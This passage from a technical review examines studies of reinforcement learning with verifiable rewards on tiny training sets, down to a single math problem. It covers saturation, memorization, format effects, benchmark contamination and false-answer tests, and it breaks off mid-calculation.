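The smallest set may also have been harder than the others. Rahman and colleagues sorted the problems into 15 bins by the number of correct answers out of 16, then took one random problem from each bin in turn, starting with the hardest. If they followed this procedure as described, a set of eight contains only problems that the model solved between one and eight times, for an average success rate of 28 percent. The larger sets draw on all 15 bins and average closer to 50 percent. Harder problems leave more to learn, which could delay saturation in the eight-problem runs.

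### How they measured saturation

Rahman and colleagues define saturation as the first step where a run's average training reward reaches 99 percent of its highest value in the whole run. They exclude the last 50 steps when looking for this point. Because the threshold depends on each run's own maximum, a run whose reward never passes 60 percent can also saturate.

They then compute three quantities for each test. The gain by saturation is the score at that step minus the score before training. The later gain is the best score from that step onward minus the score at saturation. The large-set lead compares the eight-problem run with the run on the largest available set, at the step where the eight-problem run saturated. The table shows the first two for one test per domain and the third averaged over two tests from the domain. All are in percentage points:

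| Training domain and test | Model | Saturation step | Gain by saturation | Later gain | Large-set lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 | −1.1 |
| Mathematics, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Mathematics, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| Science, SCP-Hard | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 14.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
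| Science, SCP-Hard | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 6.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Science, SCP-Hard | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Graph puzzles, Largest Island | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 19.8 | 1.9 | −1.8 |
| Graph puzzles, Largest Island | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

SCP-Hard consists of 50 questions from the same source as the science training set, so it tests for overfitting more cleanly than MATH-500, which comes from a different collection than the mathematics training problems.

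The later gain can hide a decline because it uses only the best score from saturation onward. That range includes the saturation step, so by definition the gain can't be negative, and the −1.9 for Llama must come from a slightly different calculation. If that calculation used only checkpoints after saturation, every one of them scored at least 1.9 points below the score at saturation, so Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 fell.

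### Which models kept generalizing

For the Qwen models trained on mathematics and science, scores on tests from the same domain hardly depended on training-set size throughout the run. Training on eight problems repeated almost 4,000 times worked nearly as well as training on 2,048 problems. Training on eight mathematics problems also raised accuracy on science questions, by 10.5 points on SCP-Hard for the model with extra mathematics pretraining.

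When trained on only eight problems, Llama saturated within about 60 steps in every domain. Rahman and colleagues report that smaller training sets then led to lower scores on some tests, and that Llama needed at least 512 problems to generalize well. They group Qwen on graph puzzles with Llama because Qwen's results there also depended visibly on the size of the training set.

The large-set lead in the table understates the benefit of more problems for Llama. The mathematics figure compares the two runs at step 55, when the model with 2,048 problems had made only 1.7 passes over them and had 441 steps left.

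The gains of the two families aren't directly comparable either, because the Qwen models came straight from pretraining, while the Llama models had already been tuned to follow instructions. Part of Qwen's improvement probably comes from learning to put the answer in the required box, which a model can learn as well from eight problems as from 2,048. Rahman and colleagues also report two different MATH-500 gains for what appears to be the same Qwen2.5-1.5B run, 32.1 points in one table and 42.6 in another.

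Saturation speed separates the groups less neatly than the summary suggests. Rahman and colleagues count Qwen as fast to saturate on graph puzzles, where it saturated at step 150, but count it among the models that generalize on science, where it saturated at step 161. The clear contrast is between Qwen and Llama, but these families also differ in many other ways. Comparing the two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models controls for more, since they share an architecture. The one with an additional trillion tokens of mathematics pretraining saturated after 302 steps, compared with 170 for the other, and gained more on SCP-Hard but not on MATH-500.

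Averages over tests also hide a large effect on the graph puzzles. The −1.8 for Qwen combines a 7.3-point lead for the larger set on one kind of puzzle and a 10.9-point deficit on the other, Largest Island. At the step where the eight-problem run saturated, the two runs had changed the Largest Island scores as follows:

| Training set | Change in average accuracy | Change in Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
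| 8 problems | +19.8 | +6.8 |
| 882 problems | +8.9 | +48.1 |

The model trained on eight problems had higher average accuracy but solved far fewer puzzles within 16 attempts (Pass@16), as would be expected if its answers had become concentrated on a few solutions. The pattern was reversed on the other kind of puzzle, where the model trained on the larger set had higher average accuracy but scored 4.1 points lower on Pass@16. Both results are imprecise because the test contained only 50 puzzles.

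In most other cases, Pass@16 rose along with average accuracy up to the saturation step. This is consistent with the falling Pass@256 in Chen and colleagues' run, because sixteen attempts miss many of the rare solutions that 256 attempts can find, and early improvements in formatting raise both Pass@16 and average accuracy.

### Why 100 passes hurt one study and 4,000 did not hurt the other

In experiments on Qwen2.5 models, Tan and colleagues report overfitting at 100 passes, while Rahman and colleagues report almost none at nearly 4,000. The two groups used the same learning rate, sampling temperature and KL penalty, so those settings don't explain the difference.

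The choice of problems might explain why the studies' results differ. Rahman and colleagues removed every problem that the model being trained always or never solved, so each remaining problem provided a training signal at the start. The shared easy-to-hard order of problems could also have affected the first study's results. The studies may also differ because one group compared repetition with runs that repeated little or nothing, while the other had no such run, so fresh problems might have worked better than any of its training sets.

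Chance is also hard to rule out. The error bands in Rahman and colleagues' plots cover variation from the random sampling of answers, but not from the choice of problems. With only eight problems, a different set could change the results a lot.

### Reasoning that doesn't support the answer

Rahman and colleagues tested whether a model that saturates quickly has stopped producing varied solutions. They had another language model group each model's solutions by their reasoning, then calculated the entropy of the groups. In the runs on eight mathematics problems, Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, although Llama saturated first and generalized worse.

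They then had a language model judge whether the written reasoning was what they called faithful, meaning that it contained what was needed to justify the final answer and was consistent with it. Among correct solutions to the mathematics problems, Llama's were faithful much less often than Qwen's. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama had memorized many of the answers.

Unfaithful reasoning is consistent with a model recalling the answer directly from the problem, but doesn't prove it. A weaker model may reach the right answer through a sloppy derivation, and the judge may mark a correct but abbreviated derivation as unsupported. Humans checked only a small sample of the judgments.

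Faithfulness also did not distinguish the models outside mathematics. On science, nearly all correct solutions were faithful for every model, and on graph puzzles Llama and Qwen were about equally faithful. Rahman and colleagues therefore measured variety among the faithful solutions only, and the model that generalized best scored highest on this combined measure in all three domains. Because the two measures had to be combined to fit only eight pairings of model and domain, the combined measure needs testing on other models.

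### More mathematics pretraining for Llama

To find out whether Llama's earlier training was responsible, Rahman and colleagues changed it. They took the base version of the three-billion-parameter Llama model and continued its pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned both the original and the further pretrained model on the same 43,500 mathematics problems. One version of the fine-tuning taught full reasoning traces and the other only the final written solutions. Finally, they trained each model with RLVR on eight problems:

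| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Held-out accuracy during RLVR on eight problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Solutions only | Flat or falling |
| Original | Reasoning traces | Modest gains |
| Further mathematics | Solutions only | No substantial gains |
| Further mathematics | Reasoning traces | Largest gains |

More mathematics pretraining therefore helped substantially only when the model had also learned from reasoning traces. Models that learned from these traces took longer to saturate and gave faithful reasoning more often. In their introduction, Rahman and colleagues write that mathematics pretraining makes Llama behave like Qwen, but their comparison supports this only for pretraining combined with the traces.

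The experiment is good evidence that a model's earlier training can determine whether eight problems are enough, because the same problems led to different outcomes. It is weaker evidence that faithfulness is the cause, because fine-tuning on reasoning traces has other effects, such as teaching the model to write longer solutions and perhaps to check its work.

The off-the-shelf instruction-tuned Llama, used as a reference, stayed flat or got worse on every test in this experiment, even though it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 after training on eight problems in the first. The response limit was 2,048 tokens in the first experiment and 8,192 in this one. If the shorter limit was cutting off solutions, some of the earlier gain may have come from the model learning to finish within it.

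### Easy problems and mixed ones

The variety of the problems may matter as much as their number. Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 100, 200 or 500 generated problems about counting, graphs or positions on a grid. They graded difficulty by how many of ten language models solved each problem. The easy sets contained only problems that at least two thirds of the models solved, and the mixed sets drew about equally on easy, medium and hard ones. The number of steps was fixed for each kind of problem, so smaller sets got more passes. The numbers of passes below assume that the reported batch size counts problems:

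| Task and accuracy before training | Problems | Passes | Accuracy after easy set | Accuracy after mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, 31.3% | 100 | 24 | 21.9% | 44.2% |
| | 200 | 12 | 40.0% | 43.4% |
| | 500 | 4.8 | 44.2% | 35.5% |
| Graphs, 29.4% | 100 | 12 | 33.3% | 29.1% |
| | 200 | 6 | 32.9% | 32.7% |
| | 500 | 2.4 | 36.5% | 34.0% |
| Positions, 26.1% | 100 | 40 | 49.9% | 56.6% |
| | 200 | 20 | 56.7% | 54.3% |
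| | 500 | 8 | 53.1% | 55.7% |

The model trained on 100 easy counting problems ended nearly ten points below its starting accuracy. The cause was probably numerical collapse rather than overfitting to a small set, because gradient norms spiked to more than 850 times their usual size while the validation reward fell from a peak of 0.89 at step 150 to 0.59 by step 300. The run on 100 mixed problems also made 24 passes and stayed stable, so that much repetition doesn't cause a collapse by itself.

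Bauer and colleagues conclude from the counting results that mixed problems can be five times as efficient as easy ones, because training on 100 mixed problems led to the same accuracy as training on 500 easy ones. But the test set was also mixed, so it resembled the mixed training sets and included harder problems than the easy sets did. The mixed sets also differed from the easy ones in other ways, such as graph size and the number of solution steps, so the benefit can't be credited to variety alone.

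On graph problems, the easy sets did slightly better than the mixed sets at every training-set size. Most training rollouts on these problems had no readable answer, which Bauer and colleagues attribute mainly to the token limit. Rollouts on the larger graphs in the mixed sets hit that limit more often.

More counting problems made the mixed runs worse, the opposite of what we would expect from overfitting. With 500 problems, the model trained on each one only about five times and its validation reward was still rising when training stopped, so it had probably trained too little. On the position problems, 40 passes over 100 mixed problems did as well as 8 passes over 500, which agrees with the finding that moderate repetition does little harm.

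Bauer and colleagues trained each model once, so the table doesn't show how much scores vary between runs. The counting and position tests have 200 problems each, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the drop from 44.2 to 35.5 percent is less than two standard errors of the difference. The accuracies for the mixed counting runs are 50.0, 50.5 and 40.0 percent in the paper's text but different in its table, though the drop at 500 problems appears in both.

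## Training on a single problem

The smallest possible training set is one problem. Wang and colleagues, in work first released in April 2025 and later revised, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, on such a set. With 128 copies of the problem in each batch and 1,024 rollouts per step, the 2,000 steps came to 256,000 passes and about two million rollouts. They repeated the experiment with other problems and with larger sets:

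| Training set | MATH-500 | Average of six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| One problem about wind | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| One problem about a circle | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| Both problems | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 problems, including these two | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Training on one problem worked about as well as training on 1,209. The differences between the trained models' scores are too small to rank them, since a single MATH-500 score has a standard error of about two points. Using one problem didn't reduce the amount of computation, because both runs sampled the same number of rollouts per step.

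### A problem the model could almost solve

To choose a problem, Wang and colleagues first trained the model on all 1,209 for 500 steps. They recorded its success on each problem at every pass and ranked the problems by how much that success varied. The problem at the top of the list says that the pressure $P$ of wind on a sail varies jointly as the sail's area $A$ and the cube of the wind's speed $V$. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. The model has to find the speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds:

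$$P = kAV^3, \qquad k = \frac{4}{2 \cdot 8^3} = \frac{1}{256}, \qquad V^3 = \frac{256 \cdot 32}{4} = 2048, \qquad V \approx 12.70$$

The reference answer is 12.8, which is slightly wrong. Before training, the model usually got as far as the cube root of 2048, but its final answers varied. Out of 128 samples, 57.8 percent ended in 12.7 or 12.70 and only 6.3 percent in 12.8. If the model still gave 12.8 at that rate when training began, about 40 percent of groups of eight contained a rewarded rollout, so training had a reward signal from the first step. To earn more reward, the model mostly had to learn to round the cube root incorrectly. Training with 12.7 as the reference answer worked about equally well.

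In the circle problem, a circle passes through three given points, and the task is to find the value of $m$ for which the line $mx + y - 1 = 0$ cuts off a chord of length 4. The untrained model produced the correct answer, 4/3, in 21.9 percent of samples.

Many other problems worked too. Wang and colleagues tried fourteen, one at a time. For twelve of them, the best MATH-500 score was between 64.0 and 74.4 percent. For the other two, the model almost never earned a reward, and the scores reached only 54.0 and 45.0 percent. The topic of the problem made little difference. The model solved 66.1 percent of the number theory questions in MATH-500 after training on a number theory problem and 82.3 percent after training on a precalculus problem, so it was not mainly learning the subject of its one problem.

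### Gains after the training answer is right

In both runs, the model's success rate on its training problem was close to 100 percent before step 100, but its accuracy on the benchmarks kept rising. In the wind run, average accuracy across the six benchmarks rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. In the circle run, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization.

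The circle run's larger gain started from a lower average. Subtracting each gain from its run's final average gives 31.6 percent for the wind run at step 100 and 25.8 percent for the circle run at step 500. Much of the circle run's 9.9-point gain therefore brought it up to the level the wind run had already reached when it saturated. Both runs finished about four points above that level.

In the run on 1,209 problems, by contrast, training accuracy had not saturated by step 2,000, although benchmark scores had stopped improving. Wang and colleagues write that test performance started to drop before training accuracy converged, but also that there was no significant improvement after step 1,000. The checkpoint with the best average score came at step 1,560, so scores did not decline steadily from step 1,000. All of this is consistent with a plateau and a small drop near the end.

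By step 1,000, that run had made about 106 passes over its problems, close to the 100 passes at which Tan and colleagues saw overfitting. A run on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set reached its best average, 36.7 percent, at the last step, after about 34 passes. The comparison suggests that repetition contributed to the plateau, but the two sets also contain different problems.

### Gibberish on one problem, readable answers on the others

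Late in the single-problem runs, the model's solutions to the training problem became incoherent. At step 1,300 of the wind run, they were longer and more varied than before but still readable. After about step 1,400, they were a mixture of languages and code fragments, with the correct calculation embedded in it. The same thing happened in the circle run after about step 1,800, by which point the model had written well over a million solutions to its one problem.

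The model's answers to other problems stayed normal. At step 1,860 of the wind run, it scored 74.0 percent on MATH-500, its best result in that run. Wang and colleagues show one of its test solutions from that step. The solution is readable and tries a different method from the one the model used at step 1,300. They selected this example, but a model that wrote gibberish on many test problems could hardly have scored 74 percent.

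The model had begun to answer the training problem with gibberish, but this did not spread to other prompts. Wang and colleagues describe the gibberish as overfitting to the training problem. It was not overfitting in the usual sense, because held-out accuracy was still rising when training success was already at its ceiling.

The entropy bonus is a likely cause of the gibberish, because it still favors less predictable text when every rollout is correct. The verifier checks only the final answer, so gibberish is not penalized if it ends with 12.8. Entropy and response length did rise as the solutions deteriorated. In a separate run with the entropy bonus and no reward, the model's output soon became random and its test accuracy fell to zero. The reward in the single-problem run may have prevented this by penalizing rollouts that got the answer wrong.

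On the test problems, the model also began to write "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" more often, especially after about step 1,250. In the 1,209-problem run, these words became slightly rarer. These counts are a crude measure of whether a model checks its work, but they suggest that this model's reasoning on new problems was still changing long after saturation.

### Where the late signal comes from

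GRPO gives no signal when every rollout in a group is correct. Wang and colleagues attribute the late gains to the rare failures that still occur. At a 99 percent success rate, about ten of the 128 groups in each step contain a failure, and at 99.9 percent, about one does. GRPO penalizes a failure most when it is the only one in its group. In the wind run, the gradient of the reward term stayed above zero after step 100.

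Wang and colleagues trained on the wind problem with different combinations of terms in the objective to find out which ones mattered. One of the terms they varied was weight decay, which pulls all the weights slightly toward zero at every update.

| Terms in the objective | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.8 | 15.4 |
| Reward, weight decay | 71.4 | 16.3 |
| Reward, weight decay, KL penalty | 70.8 | 15.0 |
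| Reward, weight decay, KL penalty, entropy bonus | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| Reward, entropy bonus | 75.6 | 17.1 |
| Weight decay, KL penalty | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Entropy bonus only | 63.4 | 8.8 |

The reward term produces most of the improvement by itself. Weight decay and the KL penalty make no detectable difference. The entropy bonus adds about four points on MATH-500, or about 20 of its 500 problems.

The bonus matters most after saturation. Without it, the model improved little after about step 150. Adding it raised the final six-benchmark average by 2.3 points, and raising the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 added another 0.8. Both changes make rollouts more varied and failures more frequent, as the explanation requires. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the model tries new ways of reasoning on the familiar problem and is penalized for those that lead to a wrong answer. The differences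 of 2.3 and 0.8 points are small for a comparison between single runs.

### Is this grokking?

In 2022, Power and colleagues described a pattern they called grokking. Small neural networks first memorized their training examples while doing badly on new ones, then, after many more steps, rather suddenly learned to solve the new ones too. Post-saturation generalization resembles grokking because test accuracy improves after training accuracy has reached its ceiling.

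Grokking usually depends strongly on regularization, especially weight decay, which gradually favors simpler solutions over memorized ones. Wang and colleagues argue that their result differs from grokking because the model improves just as much without weight decay.

That is good evidence that weight decay isn't needed, but the experiment could not have shown whether it would help. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$ and the weight decay coefficient was 0.01. In the usual implementation, each update multiplies the weights by $1 - 10^{-8}$, so all 16,000 updates shrink them by about 0.016 percent, and removing that shrinkage would be unlikely to change anything.

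The shape of the test accuracy curve distinguishes the two better. In grokking, test accuracy stays poor long after the network has memorized its training data. In the wind run, most of the test improvement came before or during saturation, and the rest was gradual. This later improvement does depend on the entropy bonus, which some researchers would count as a form of regularization. The evidence therefore rules out weight decay as the explanation, but not every kind of regularization.

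### How much of the gain is format?

About 40 percent of the base model's outputs on MATH-500 ended in endless repetition, according to slides from a 2025 NeurIPS talk by Wang and colleagues. Training that only taught the model to stop and state an answer would raise its score considerably.

Wang and colleagues measured this effect with a format reward, which gives 1 to any rollout with a readable final answer, right or wrong. Training on the wind problem with this reward raised MATH-500 accuracy to 65.4 percent and the six-benchmark average to 29.2. The wind run can then be divided into stages:

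| Model | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 17.6 |
| Best result with the format reward | 29.2 |
| Correctness reward, step 100 | 31.6 |
| Correctness reward, best checkpoint | 35.0 |

When training on a single problem, a reward for format alone, with none for correctness, produces about two thirds of the total gain of 17.4 points and 80 percent of the gain on MATH-500. The format reward also produces much of the gain from training on 1,209 problems, bringing the average to 28.7 percent. Much of the similarity between the two results therefore comes from correcting the model's output format, which either training set can do.

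Four of the twelve other single problems that worked brought MATH-500 accuracy to between 64.0 and 65.6 percent, no better than the format reward did. Two of those four runs had their best score at step 20 or step 80, so they showed no benefit from long training. Post-saturation generalization happens with only some problems.

Wang and colleagues also trained on just the last step of the wind problem, the cube root of 2048. The average reached 30.0 percent, less than a point above the result of training on the full problem with the format reward. They suggest that the full problem works better because its several different steps give the model more ways of reasoning to explore.

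The share of responses with boxed answers is further evidence that the remaining gain is real. The base model put a final answer in the required box in 59.6 percent of its MATH-500 responses. That share was 97.4 percent at step 60 and 94.2 percent at step 1,860, while accuracy rose from 69.8 to 74.0 percent between those steps. If all the correct answers were boxed, the proportion of boxed answers that were correct rose from about 60 percent before training to 72 percent at step 60 and 79 percent at step 1,860.

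A second language model regraded the same responses, accepting a correct answer anywhere in the text. Its scores stayed within four points of the original scores at every checkpoint, and it gave the base model 35.8 percent instead of 36.0. The base model was therefore not losing points for correct answers written outside the box. But this check can't rule out that training raised scores simply by stopping responses from getting stuck in loops, because those responses contain no answer for either grader to find.

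A worked example in the prompt can also produce much of the gain from training. Wang and colleagues put the wind problem and a solution before each test question they gave the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model's average score rose from 22.4 to 37.4 percent, compared with 40.2 percent after reinforcement learning on the same problem. No weights changed, so the model must already have had most of the ability that training seemed to add. But the method was unreliable. It helped the smaller model much less, and the slides by Wang and colleagues report that the circle problem worked poorly as a prompt even though it was excellent for training.

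### The best of a hundred checkpoints

Wang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average over the six benchmarks. Because they used the same benchmarks to choose the checkpoint and to report its accuracy, some of that accuracy is luck.

The evaluations on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 sampled eight answers per problem, and each benchmark has 30 or 40 problems. At the reported accuracies, this sampling adds a standard error of up to 0.67 points to the six-benchmark average. The highest of 100 independent readings lies about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so by this rough calculation the best checkpoint could look up to 1.7 points better than it is.

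Choosing the run's best checkpoint hardly affects the rise from 17.6 to 35.0 percent, and it matters little to the comparison with 1,209 problems because both runs used the same selection rule. But the gain of 3.4 points after saturation is the difference between an ordinary checkpoint at step 100 and the best one of the run, so luck could explain up to half of it. The ablation scores have a larger bias, because Wang and colleagues picked the best checkpoint for each benchmark separately.

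Someone could remove the bias without new training by using half of the benchmark problems to choose the checkpoint and reporting its accuracy on the other half.

### Smaller gains on other models

Wang and colleagues repeated the wind experiment on five other models. The last column gives the gain from one problem as a share of the gain from 1,209:

| Model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of the gain |
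|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 | 58% |

Training on one problem nearly matched training on all 1,209 only for the two mathematics models that came straight from pretraining. The other models did clearly or slightly better with the full set. Wang and colleagues had picked the wind problem using the training history of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so another problem might have suited the other models better. With sixteen problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 21.0 percent, nearly matching its result with the full set.

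Llama gained only 1.5 points, and selecting the best checkpoint could account for much of that. Its training was also unstable, and performance started to fall before step 200 in almost every setup. The DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason by imitating a larger model's solutions, got worse after about 100 steps when trained on one problem but kept improving for longer when trained on four or sixteen. Models trained with RLVR on a single problem therefore do not always keep improving long after saturation.

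### Contaminated benchmarks

The models that gained the most may have seen some of the test problems during pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 percent of each problem's text and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems, and its continuations contained the correct answer for 53.6 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. Qwen's figures were only 0 and 2 percent on a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the model came out.

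*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast with 80 percent of each problem visible. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58 percent of the MATH-500 problems and none from AIME 2025. On a set of factual questions, it completed the text no better than Llama did, so it is not simply unusually good at text completion.

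Contamination makes the absolute MATH-500 scores unreliable. The other benchmarks help to show whether it also explains the benefit of single-problem training. The next table combines the completion rates that Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured on the 7-billion-parameter model with Wang and colleagues' results on the smaller one. The last two columns refer to training on the wind problem.

| Benchmark | Problems completed word for word | Before training | Format reward | Correctness reward |
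|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 36.0 | 65.4 | 72.8 |
| AMC | 42.2% | 28.1 | 43.8 | 51.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 6.7 | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 8.1 | 22.1 | 29.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| OlympiadBench | not tested | 22.2 | 31.6 | 33.5 |

The correctness reward's advantage over the format reward is 7.4 points on MATH-500 and 7.7 on MinervaMath. If the correctness reward mainly helped the model recall test problems, this advantage should be largest on MATH-500 and disappear on MinervaMath. The MinervaMath difference is about two standard errors with 272 problems, so it is probably real. The AIME 2025 difference of 3.3 points is one problem out of 30.

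This comparison is limited because the smaller model may have memorized different problems from the larger one and because, as Wu, Tu and colleagues point out, word-for-word completion misses problems that the model saw in another wording. In their talk, Wang and colleagues accepted that contamination occurs but denied that it overturns their conclusion. The MinervaMath scores support their claim that there is a gain beyond format, but not the size of the headline figures.

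Switching to a newer Qwen model doesn't solve the problem. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports similar memorization in the Qwen3 series, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B but not in the Llama and OLMo models it tested.

### Later tests

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested single-example training on logic puzzles as well as mathematics, with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used Pass@k before training to measure how well each model could already do a task. Training on one example helped mainly where this initial Pass@k was high, or on the task the example came from. It achieved little on unfamiliar tasks, although ordinary training on many problems worked and, for example, raised Qwen's score on a set of synthetic logic puzzles from 1.5 to 42.6 percent.

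In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues included some uncontaminated tests. In one group of puzzles, called Operation, neither model could complete a single truncated problem word for word, yet both had a high Pass@k. They conclude that prior ability matters more than contamination. Wu, Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about a related question, why Qwen improves even with random rewards. They generated new arithmetic problems and found that random rewards gave no reliable gain on them. In *Mirage or Method?*, however, random rewards raised Qwen's score on the Operation puzzles from 27.2 to 53.6 percent. Contamination therefore can't be necessary for such gains, though it may still enlarge them on MATH-500.

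The arithmetic problems also provide a test of ordinary RLVR. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on 700 of them with a reward for correct answers and improved steadily on the other 300. It eventually scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the model before RLVR. Memorized test problems can't explain that gain, but because the training set had 700 problems, the result doesn't show that training on a single problem would have the same effect.

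Reports on single-problem training in 2026 are mixed:

- *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one carefully selected example improved results in physics, chemistry and biology as well as mathematics. This fits an earlier result by Wang and colleagues, whose model rose from 48.0 to 55.8 percent on the science questions of ARC-Easy after training on the circle problem.
- *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) found that one-shot training did worse than GRPO on most benchmarks, often saturating early and then making little progress. The paper promotes a competing method and attributes the weakness to updates on single responses. Wang and colleagues used groups of eight, so this may not have been a faithful repetition of their experiment.
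- *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six problems, one at a time, and rewarded the model's own confidence instead of correct answers. The rewarded answers were mostly wrong, but the model's answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. Two problems are very few, and both came from MATH-500.

The last result suggests that training on one problem can strengthen a model's general tendency to give its most likely answer. This helps on new problems if that answer is usually correct. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect with random rewards on a narrow set of prompts. Such training improved Qwen's mathematics but lowered OLMo 3's accuracy on grade-school word problems.

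A better test of the original claim would train one copy of a model on a single problem with a correctness reward and another with a format reward, then compare their accuracy on newly generated problems. If the first copy's advantage kept growing after saturation, neither format repair nor contamination could explain it. Repeating each training run several times would show whether a difference of three or four points is reproducible.

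### What one problem can rule out

After training on one problem 256,000 times, the model did better on new problems than it had at the start, and better than it had when its training accuracy saturated. Heavy repetition therefore does not necessarily lower held-out accuracy, and a training score near 100 percent is not a sufficient reason to stop a run. A large held-out gain also does not show that the model learned much from the content of its training problems, since one problem can hardly contain the algebra, geometry and probability on which the model improved.

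But a medium-sized training set may leave more room for overfitting than a single problem does, so the result does not show that a few hundred passes over a thousand problems are harmless. In the single-problem run, the reward signal almost vanished by step 100, when all but a few of the 128 groups contained only successes. In the run on 1,209 problems, training accuracy never reached its ceiling, so the model kept receiving strong updates on problems it still got wrong. Those are the problems where learning the answer without a sound derivation would raise the reward most. The larger set also had over a thousand answers to learn instead of one.

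Wang and colleagues also report the accuracy of single answers, not Pass@k for large k, so their experiment doesn't measure how many problems the model can solve when given many attempts. The model could have become more reliable on most test problems while losing the ability to solve others within 256 attempts, as happened in the run by Chen and colleagues.

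## Tests for memorized answers

Training and held-out curves can't show whether a model has memorized answers. One way to test for this is to train the model on a false answer to a problem. If it learns to give that answer, it must be either recalling it or making a mistake that training has rewarded.

### Training on a false answer

Wang and colleagues did this with their single problem about wind on a sail. The correct answer is about 12.7, and the reference answer in their dataset is 12.8. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four different reference answers and kept the rest of the objective the same:

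| Reference answer | Did the model learn to give it? | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 36.0 | 6.7 |
| 12.8 | Yes | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| 12.7 | Yes | 73.4 | 17.9 |
| 4 | Yes | 57.0 | 9.2 |
| 929725 | No | 64.4 | 9.6 |

The untrained model occasionally answered 4, so some rollouts earned a reward. The model had practically no chance of answering 929725. In the run that rewarded 929725, every rollout scored 0, every advantage was 0, and only the entropy bonus, the KL penalty and weight decay changed the weights.

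The run with the unreachable answer therefore works as a control. Two other runs on the wind problem, with the entropy bonus but no reward term, reached 63.4 and 65.4 percent on MATH-500. All three runs without an effective reward scored within two points of each other, and the run that rewarded the answer 4 scored six to eight points below them. The two runs with false answers differ by 7.4 points, which is 37 problems, or about 2.4 standard errors if the scores are treated as independent.

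If the model had only memorized 4 as the answer to this one problem, its score on other problems should not have fallen. For example, when the model began filling its solutions to the wind problem with gibberish, its answers to test problems stayed normal. The lower score suggests that learning the answer 4 taught the model something broader, such as stating a result that doesn't follow from its calculation.

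GRPO's credit assignment may explain this. Whenever one rollout in a group ends in 4, training penalizes the others, including those that worked out the cube root correctly. When the target is 929725, all the rollouts score the same, so sound reasoning is never penalized. Training toward 12.8 also penalizes rollouts that end in 12.7, but the two kinds of rollout can share every step except the final rounding, so the rewards and penalties for the shared steps largely cancel. A habit of rounding slightly wrong would also make few other answers wrong.

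Four runs on one problem are weak evidence for this. Training on either of two other single problems led to lower MATH-500 scores than learning the false answer 4 did. Those two problems almost never produced a reward, one because its reference answer was wrong and the other because it was too hard. So whether memorizing a false answer does more harm than having no reward may depend on the problem. The AIME scores for 4 and 929725 also hardly differ.

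The scores are also hard to compare because each comes from the best checkpoint of its run. The model may have reached 57.0 percent before it had fully learned to answer 4, and then gotten worse. The 64.4 percent may also come from early in its run, since with the entropy bonus alone, the model scored best after 20 steps and then deteriorated. The run with the unreachable answer also had a KL penalty, which may have slowed any such decline, but the best scores don't show which model was better at the end.

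Changing a number in the problem would show whether the model recalls 4 or makes the same mistake each time. If the pressure is 27 pounds instead of 32, then

$$V^3 = \frac{256 \cdot 27}{4} = 1728, \qquad V = 12$$

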